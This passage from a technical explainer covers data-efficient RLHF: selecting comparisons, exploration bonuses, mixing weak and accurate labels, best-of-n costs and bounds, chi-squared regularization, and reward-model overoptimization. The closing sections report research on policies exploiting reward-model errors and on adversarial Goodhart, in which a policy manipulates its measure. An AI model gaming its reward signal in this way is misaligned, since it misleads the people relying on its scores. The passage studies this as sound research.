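The curve passes through 50% at $n = a$ and approaches 100% as labels accumulate, faster when $b$ is larger. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match a given number of selected ones. According to the projection, a million selected labels would match a billion offline labels. Going from 20,000 to a million selected labels, a 50-fold increase, raises the matching number of offline labels from 200,000 to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase. Since $50^{2.18}$ is about 5,000, $b$ must be roughly 2.2 times as large for information-directed training as for offline training.

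The projection therefore extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment. It assumes that offline training would keep improving until it won nearly every comparison, although all its labels compare responses from the starting policy. If offline training levelled off below the win rate projected for a million selected labels, no number of offline labels would reach that rate. If information-directed training levelled off first, the saving would be smaller. The result is also sensitive to the fit. With a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a $b$ only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

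### When selection pays

The fitted curves suggest that careful selection saves more labels as the number of labels grows, which is surprising because a large random sample should cover most things anyway. One reason could be that a better reward model can already predict most outcomes, so fewer random pairs are informative. If half of all pairs are informative, perfect selection can at most halve the number of labels needed, but if only one in fifty is, it can cut the number fiftyfold. However, the difference in quality can shrink even as the saving in labels grows, since ten times as many labels may add only a point or two to the win rate once it has nearly levelled off.

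Selection did stop helping at large budgets in a simpler setting. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained language models on classification tasks, using cheap labels first and accurate ones second. Using the accurate labels on the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a medium budget, a difference close to the variation between runs. At budgets four and sixteen times as large, it made no difference. Selection may have kept helping in the DeepMind experiment because a policy in online training keeps writing new kinds of responses that the reward model has to learn to judge, whereas a classifier learns one fixed task.

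In online DPO, selecting comparisons may not be worthwhile at any budget. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions, using labels from various reward models and judge models. Their selection method picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs whose DPO-implied scores differ most. It did not consistently beat random selection, and each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long.

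The method did help where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, so its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 points with one reward model and 12 with another. Its accuracy barely changed when it was trained on selected pairs. The difference between random and selected pairs was much smaller for the other small models.

These results don't directly contradict DeepMind's, because the two methods select different pairs. A large gap in the policy's implied scores means the policy can already tell the two responses apart, while DeepMind's algorithm selects pairs on which the reward heads disagree. Oh and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model that could apply what it learned from each label to many more responses. The slowdown matters less with human labellers, because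 their time and wages would usually outweigh the extra computation.

Large gaps can still be useful if a reward model estimates them well. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected candidate responses from 30 open-weight models and had a judge model compare one pair per prompt. Like the DeepMind researchers, they used an ensemble of small heads to estimate each score and its uncertainty. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, selects the pair with the largest plausible gap. If two responses have estimated scores of 2 and 0, each give or take 1, the largest plausible gap is 4.

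Pairs with large plausible gaps produced better reward models and better policies than the most uncertain pairs did. With as few as one-sixth as many labels, they matched or beat datasets built by fixed rules. Thirty models of different sizes probably offer more pairs with large gaps than sixteen samples from one policy. The DeepMind algorithm uses both criteria. It requests labels for the pair on which the heads disagree, and also trains the policy on the pair with the widest estimated gap.

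### Encouraging unfamiliar responses

Selection can only choose among responses that the policy writes. If the best response is very improbable, sixteen samples are unlikely to include it, and labels can't show how good it is unless it is sampled. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this can be a serious problem, using an example with two possible responses where the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Online DPO can then remain well short of the best policy for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ labels, which is about 260 for $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. A smaller $\beta$ makes it worthwhile to move to responses that are rarer under the reference policy, and these take longer to sample.

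Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

In each round, the current policy generates one response and the reference policy generates the other, $\tilde y_i$. The new term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, which leaves more probability for responses that neither policy has tried. XPO thus treats unfamiliar responses as promising until labels show otherwise, and the policy improves if they turn out to be good.

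Leaving out logarithms and some smaller factors, the shortfall after $T$ labels is at most of order

$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C}{T}}$$

where $R$ is the range of the true reward. The coverability $C$ measures how well the best conceivable sampling distribution would cover every policy under consideration. The offline guarantees depended on how well the reference policy itself did this. In the example with two responses, $C$ is at most 2 however rare the better response is.

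The bound's weakness is its exponential factor. Raising $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of labels needed for the same guarantee by about nine million. The factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response that leads by 5 points wins 99.3% of the time, so almost every label is the same and gives little information about the size of the lead. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) proves a bound for a method called SE-POPO in which $R^3$ replaces the exponential. For $R = 5$, the factor is 125 instead of 22,000.

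Other bonuses depend on which responses the developer has already had labelled. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has appeared in the data. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonus is 1 for a new response and 0.1 for one that has appeared 99 times. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so a small network estimates $N$. If the true score is linear in known features, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth.

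Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a bonus called DEPO that works with pairs. It represents each pair by a vector $\psi$, the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses. The bonus is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

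where the sum runs over past pairs. With $\lambda = 1$ and vectors of length 1, a pair in an entirely new direction gets 1, and a pair in the same direction as 99 earlier ones gets 0.1.

DEPO's guarantee also bounds the total shortfall at order $\sqrt{T}$ and assumes linear scores. Exploration contributes a term of order $d\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ features, or $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ when the pairs cover every direction to a degree $\gamma$. The theorem doesn't establish that varied data reduce the shortfall from exploration, although Zhang and colleagues present the second expression as an improvement for such data. It limits $\psi$ to a length of 1, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $1/d$, and the second expression is then never smaller than the first.

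In their experiments, all the bonuses improved on online DPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the percentage of programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved. POPO is the training method inside SE-POPO.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before online training | 10.2 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
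| Online DPO | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

Online DPO without a bonus raised the AlpacaEval score by 26 points, and the best bonus added another 5. In Xie and colleagues' own test, XPO beat online DPO by 2 points on each of two chat benchmarks, but they warn that separate runs can differ by 3 or 4 points.

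A bonus can also lead to the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with responses A, B and C, where A is the best. An earlier bonus method favours B and C because it is uncertain how they compare with A. But it draws both responses from the current policy, so it keeps comparing B with C and collects no information about A. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls. XPO instead takes one response from the reference policy. If that policy mostly writes bad responses, the other response nearly always wins, so the labels provide very little information.

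Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous version, so that the policy supplying the second response improves too. Their bound avoids the exponential factors, but it covers only a fixed list of responses to a single prompt and grows with the square of the list's length, so it gives no useful number for text. DEPO's tests support at least the objection to drawing the second response from a fixed policy. After three iterations, drawing both responses from the current policy gave an average reward of 0.21, compared with −2.63 when one came from the reference policy.

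Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, question the broader practice of choosing comparisons by criteria from classical experimental design, such as G-optimality, which minimizes the largest remaining value of $\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi$. They argue that these criteria ignore the structure of preference learning, and propose an algorithm whose guarantee on the number of labels depends on how difficult the particular problem is.

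### A few good labels or many poor ones

A developer can also spend the same money on labels of different quality. Mallen and Belrose set hypothetical prices of $1 for an accurate label and $0.10 for a weak one. The weak labels came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the model being trained had 8 billion. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three tasks, and the proportion of weak labels that achieved it.

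| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, ten weak labels are better than one accurate label because they still point the model in the right direction. Once training on weak labels has nearly converged, more of them add little, and the money is better spent on accurate ones. At $257, the best mixture had roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 accurate ones, with about half the money spent on each. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, human comparisons similarly overtook machine-made labels on helpfulness only at the largest budget.

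The best mixture changes at different budgets for different models. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. A few hundred were enough to bring out most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model knew about a set of exam questions, but they were not always enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. Mixing weak and accurate labels also helped less when the weak labels were better. All these tasks had correct answers, so the results may not carry over to preferences.

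In the preference setting, accurate labels can train a model that produces the weak ones. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) collect a small batch of true labels on the current policy's responses at intervals during training. They use these labels to update a reward model, which then labels many more pairs of fresh responses for DPO. The policy trains on both kinds of labels, but the reward model trains only on the true ones. In their main tests on artificial tasks, they started with 1,600 true labels, collected 1,000 to 4,000 more during training, and had the reward model label 16,000 to 64,000 pairs.

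In one task, the policy had to write a short text using as many words as possible from a list of 30. D2PO reached a given reward with 100 new labels, while online DPO on true labels alone needed 300. D2PO also learned faster or reached a higher reward on two other artificial tasks, but had no clear advantage on arithmetic. In a more realistic chat setting with 500 labels from GPT-4, it reached a higher reward, though AlpacaEval scores had no consistent pattern.

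D2PO depends on keeping the reward model up to date. A reward model trained on 50,000 labels and then left fixed had accuracy close to 50% at times on the policy's latest responses, no better than guessing. D2PO's reward model remained accurate with far fewer labels. Which pairs received true labels mattered less. Choosing the pairs with the smallest gap in estimated score generally worked about as well as choosing at random, perhaps because a small gap can mean either that two different responses are close in quality or that both have the same content.

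The model that supplies the extra labels also needs to be separate from the policy. A second DPO model, trained only on the true labels, did about as well as an ordinary reward model. But when the policy labelled its own responses, training failed on two of the four artificial tasks and gave poor results on a third. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the policy was a worse judge because it had trained on its own noisy labels as well as the true ones.

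## Best-of-n: spending queries when the model answers

A developer with a reward model can improve the answers users see without training the policy further. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Because the weights don't change, every answer requires n samples and n reward model queries for as long as the model is in use.

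At the hosted prices and response lengths used earlier, one candidate costs $0.000065 to sample and $0.00005 to score. Best-of-16 therefore costs about $0.0018 per answer, 28 times as much as a single unscored response. The samples can run in parallel, so the wait needn't be 28 times as long.

### When training once is cheaper

Training has a large one-off cost, after which each answer takes one sample. If training costs $T$, a sample $c_s$ and a query $c_q$, the two approaches cost the same after

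$$\frac{T}{n\,(c_s + c_q) - c_s}$$

answers. The price of labels drops out, because both approaches use the same reward model.

The four million samples and scores in the earlier budget cost $460. If the updates bring the whole training run to $2,000, best-of-16 is cheaper than training for the first 1.1 million answers. Best-of-4 is cheaper for the first 5 million, and best-of-1,000 for only the first 17,000. A service that answers 100,000 prompts a day would reach 1.1 million in 11 days, whereas an internal tool that answers 500 a day would take six years.

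This calculation assumes that both approaches give equally good answers and that the trained policy stays in use. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) notes that a developer who often changes the base model or the goal has to train again each time, while best-of-n only needs a different reward model. Some developers can't train the model at all. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve another company's in-car assistant but can only send it prompts and receive responses. A developer who has the weights can also train the model to imitate best-of-n's choices, and then draw one sample per answer.

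In theoretical work, too, the best way to divide computation between training and sampling depends on the conditions. In the model analysed in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra sampling is a better use of computation than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) adds that training can make each later sample more useful, which justifies more training until that effect levels off.

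Varying the number of samples from question to question can also save tokens. In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), fitting such a method took about 30 million tokens, and the fitted method used 2,150 fewer tokens per question than the best fixed number of samples. The total savings matched the tokens used for fitting after roughly 14,000 questions.

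### What n samples can achieve

The table shows what best-of-n achieves with a perfect scorer, if rewards follow a normal distribution and no response comes up twice.

| n | KL divergence from the reference policy (nats) | Chance of beating one ordinary sample | Expected gain in reward (standard deviations) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | $0.0005 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | $0.0018 |
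| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | $0.115 |

The best of $n$ responses beats one more response drawn the same way with probability $n/(n+1)$, because that extra response is the best of all $n+1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. The expected gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, so increasing $n$ from 16 to 1,000 requires about 62 times as much sampling but less than doubles the gain.

To find the KL divergence, take a response that outscores a fraction $u$ of the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n returns it only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so its probability becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times what it was. With n = 4, the highest-scoring responses become four times as probable and a median response half as probable. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns gives

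$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of $\log u$ for the best of n samples is $-1/n$.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, even at n = 1,000, where the formula gives 5.91. The chance of winning, counting a tie as half a win, cannot exceed 75%, because the opponent also gives the better response half the time.

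The formula is accurate when repeated samples are unlikely, as with most long answers. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", it can greatly overestimate the divergence, even at n = 20. Published comparisons that use the formula may therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is for a given divergence. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n's win rate at a given KL divergence is nearly as high as that of the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective.

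An alternative is to keep sampling until a response reaches a set score. If one response in 16 reaches it, this takes 16 samples on average. The accepted response beats an ordinary sample 96.9% of the time, at a divergence of 2.77 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-n needs 31 samples for the same win rate but diverges by only 2.47 nats.

### When the scores are wrong

A large n can still help when the scorer is imperfect. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the true gain is half the gain in the table, and more samples always help. But in tests by Schweisthal and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy sometimes peaked and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's score kept rising.

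Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, with both normally distributed. At small n, best-of-n benefits if correct answers score higher on average. At large n only the highest scores matter, and if wrong answers' scores vary more, the highest score eventually belongs to a wrong answer. The crossover comes at roughly

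$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 samples if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but at 7 if it is 1.5. A modest difference in spread can decide whether best-of-16 helps, and the reward model's average accuracy may not reveal that difference. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover without labels and stop sampling there. They fit two normal distributions to the scores of the sampled responses and treat the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers.

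### The best n for a given error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss without assuming any particular distribution of scores. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on the reference policy's responses. They then compare best-of-n with any better policy $\pi^*$ that the developer might want to match. How hard it is to match depends on the coverage

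$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average factor by which $\pi^*$ raises the probability of the responses it gives. A policy that picks at random from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses has C = 10. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the rewards, best-of-n falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

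$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The term $C/n$ accounts for the loss from good responses that the samples miss, and it shrinks as n grows. A response that is 500 times more probable under $\pi^*$ than under the reference policy takes about 500 samples from the reference policy to find. This factor averages C over the responses that $\pi^*$ gives, so at most a share $C/n$ of them can have a factor above n.

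The term $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ accounts for bad responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable, so it can raise the mean squared error by at most a factor of n, and the root-mean-square error by at most $\sqrt{n}$. The worst case is an error concentrated on about one response in n. For example, if the reward model overrates one response in 16 by 0.4 points and scores the rest exactly, then $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A single sample is overrated 6% of the time, but sixteen samples include at least one overrated response 64% of the time, and best-of-16 will return an overrated response if the others are about equally good.

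The best n balances the two losses. Setting $C/n$ equal to $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ gives $n^{3/2} = C/\varepsilon$, so

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}$$

With C = 10 and an error of 0.01, this gives n = 100, and each term is 0.1. If the error is eight times smaller, the best n is four times as large, at 400, and each term falls to 0.025.

More labels therefore raise the useful number of samples only slowly. In simple statistical models, the root-mean-square error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so reducing it eightfold takes 64 times as many labels. A developer with 5,000 comparisons would need that reduction to justify a fourfold increase in n, which means collecting 320,000 comparisons in total, costing $416,000 at $1.30 each. More labels would not remove any error caused by the reward model's design.

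### What tuning n can't fix

At the best n, the shortfall is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for a fixed C. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general by constructing, for every n, a case in which the shortfall is at least of that order even though C stays small, apart from logarithmic factors. If n is small, no algorithm could find the good responses with so few samples, and if n is large, best-of-n picks overrated responses.

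A better selection rule could improve on best-of-n's rate of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The lower bound for every algorithm, whatever its computing budget, is $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which is proportional to the error $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times as large as $\varepsilon$. Reaching the lower rate takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples, or 1,000 in this example, whereas the best n for best-of-n is of order 100.

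Best-of-n already reaches the lower rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if $\pi^*$ raises no response's probability by more than a modest factor. The loss from missed responses then falls exponentially with n, so a few samples are enough and the reward model's errors have less effect. This condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers. If a fifth of the reference policy's answers are correct, a policy that gives only correct answers can make each of them five times as probable. The gap matters more for open-ended tasks, where the best policy may strongly favour a few very rare responses.

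### Separating sampling from caution

In best-of-n, a larger n both widens the search and increases the reliance on extreme scores. The remedy is to control the reliance separately, with a penalty based on the χ² divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

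This penalty tracks how much a policy can amplify the reward model's errors, which the KL divergence measures poorly. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to responses that it has made 10,000 times more probable. The KL divergence rises by less than 0.1 nats because it takes the logarithm of that factor, while the χ² divergence uses the factor itself and rises to about 50.

With the χ² penalty in place of the KL penalty, the best policy is

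$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows in proportion to the score above the cutoff, instead of exponentially. For the earlier example of four equally likely responses with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the cutoff is 0 and the probabilities become 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%, compared with 81%, 11%, 4% and 4% under the KL penalty. The difference is much larger for rare responses. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the χ² penalty never makes a response more than 11 times as probable, while the KL penalty can raise a very rare one about 22,000-fold.

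*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) had already used this penalty in a training method called χPO. Solving the formula above for the score gives $\lambda + \beta\,\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the cutoff cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. χPO changes one line of DPO by replacing each log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response has become ten times as probable while the rejected one's probability hasn't changed, DPO's margin is 0.23 and χPO's is 1.13. The update's weight is then 0.44 in DPO but 0.24 in χPO, so χPO pushes less hard on a response that has already gained a lot. χPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the developer wants to match, whereas Song and colleagues showed that DPO needs coverage of every policy. *SquareχPO* (Zhou,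 Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to corrupted and privacy-protected labels by replacing its logarithmic loss with a squared one.

To apply the penalty without training, Huang and colleagues sample from the reweighted policy as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the factor $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ averages 1 over those responses.
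3. Go through a further n responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at the cutoff to 1 at the highest possible score.
4. Return the first response accepted, or one extra sample if none is.

With a cutoff of 0.4 and a top score of 1, a response that scores 0.7 has a 50% chance of acceptance. Because the method doesn't simply pick the highest-scoring response, drawing more responses doesn't make it favour extreme scores. The number of samples determines only how closely the output follows the intended policy, while $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ and enough samples, the shortfall is of order $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound. Reducing the error eightfold then reduces the shortfall eightfold, but takes about eight times as many samples.

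### Results on maths problems

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and four reward models. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples. The χ² method could use up to that many, and its results are for the best of several values of $\beta$. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over a single sample, to within about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | χ² method |
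|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.10 | +5.61 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.12 | +12.03 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.12 | +12.44 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than not selecting at all, and the χ² method prevented this loss. Its extra caution brought no benefit with the two strongest reward models. The comparison also favours the χ² method, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed n at 8,192, a value that few developers would use. That many candidates would cost 94 cents per answer at the earlier prices and response lengths.

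Block, who co-wrote that study, later defended best-of-n with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). They point out that in the earlier study's experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat the χ² method, or needed fewer samples. They also change the theoretical goal from average reward to win rate, and measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks a pair of responses wrongly. By this standard, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it fails under average reward involve rare responses with very high rewards, and missing those barely changes the win rate.

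Too large an n can still reduce the win rate, so Sriraman and Block propose a simpler safeguard. The developer draws n samples and returns one at random from the $n/M$ highest-scoring. With n = 1,000 and M = 16, the choice is among the top 63. As n grows, the result approaches a random choice from the highest-scoring sixteenth of the reference policy's responses, so extra samples don't increase the reliance on extreme scores. The developer still has to choose an M that suits the reward model's accuracy.

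The right amount of caution may also differ between prompts. Hsu and colleagues argue for selecting aggressively when few responses score near the maximum and more cautiously when many do. Their method uses each prompt's scores to estimate how common these high-scoring responses are, then adjusts the weighting between exponential and linear.

### Choosing n from past outcomes

Each of these methods has a setting whose best value depends on the reward model's errors, which you can't determine from its scores alone. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to choose n from records of ordinary use that contain one response and one true outcome for each prompt, such as a user's rating or whether the answer was correct.

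Their estimate uses the factor $n u^{n-1}$ from the KL calculation. To find $u$ for a recorded response, the developer draws fresh responses to the same prompt and measures the share that the recorded response outscores. If it outscores 90% of them, best-of-4 would make it 2.9 times as probable, so its outcome gets a weight of 2.9 in the estimate. The outcome of a median response gets a weight of 0.5. The developer can reuse the same records and fresh samples for every n and needs no new labels.

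At n = 256, a response at the 90th percentile has almost no effect on the estimate, so the estimate depends on a few top-scoring records and becomes noisy. Adding a model that predicts outcomes reduces the noise. Without it, the confidence intervals at n = 256 were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

The developer can then pick the n with the highest estimated value. A more cautious rule is to pick the n whose improvement over a single sample has the highest lower confidence limit, and to use n = 1 if no limit is above zero. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the OASST reward model, always using n = 256 often lowered accuracy. Both rules did much better, and the cautious one led to a harmful n less often.

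## How far a reward model can be optimized, given the labels behind it

Best-of-n and policy training both search for responses that the reward model scores highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and searching harder finds more of both kinds. This is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and the idea to earlier work, including Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

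### When errors slow the gain and when they reverse it

Suppose the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Among responses with a score of $c$, the average gold reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{score} = c] = c \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{gold}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

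If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, responses that score 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and responses that score 4 have an average of 2. On average, half of each score is error, but selecting for higher scores still finds better responses. Gao and colleagues prove this and point out that such noise can't explain why the gold reward would fall.

The gold reward falls only if errors make up a growing share of the score as the score rises. This happens when scores vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones, as in Yano and colleagues' account of best-of-n. It also happens when extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, because an extreme score then most likely comes from an extreme error.

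*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty gives little protection against such heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a policy moves 0.1% of its probability to the most overrated responses, which originally had a total probability of one in a billion. The KL divergence rises by only 0.013 nats. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, those responses score about 6 points too high, so the average score rises by about 0.006. If the errors have heavy tails and those responses score 10,000 points too high, the average rises by 10, although 99.9% of the policy's responses are no better than before. Limiting the range of the scores prevents this.

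Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their own experiments to what David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Longer answers may usually be better among ordinary responses, for example, and the reward model may then give its highest scores to answers far longer than any in its training data, where extra length no longer helps. In the same classification, selecting for noise is regressional Goodhart, and causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. If informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length can produce long answers that aren't informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

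### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking the true reward during training would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO.

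In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that the reward model's errors offset the gain sooner. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gain from best-of-n would peak at 1.25 standard deviations when $d = 2.5$, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats.

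The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward well for up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 samples and an answer about a tornado from 100. The reward model's own score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

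Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before the gold reward fell. More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. If each comparison costs $1.30, a developer would have to spend about $2,600 before the reward model became useful. Newer reward models start from much stronger language models and may need fewer labels.

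PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a higher divergence. A KL budget that suits best-of-n may therefore be much too small for PPO. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by the reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the gold reward curves looked more alike, and PPO's peaked higher.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO acted like stopping training early. The penalized policy settled at a smaller divergence, but its gold reward was no higher than that of an unpenalized policy at the same divergence. The penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between that score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

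Policy size made less difference to overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both. The researchers also used the PPO formula to estimate how much retraining the reward model would help. If the coefficients stay the same, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds with a new reward model in each adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four.

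### The same curve without a reward model

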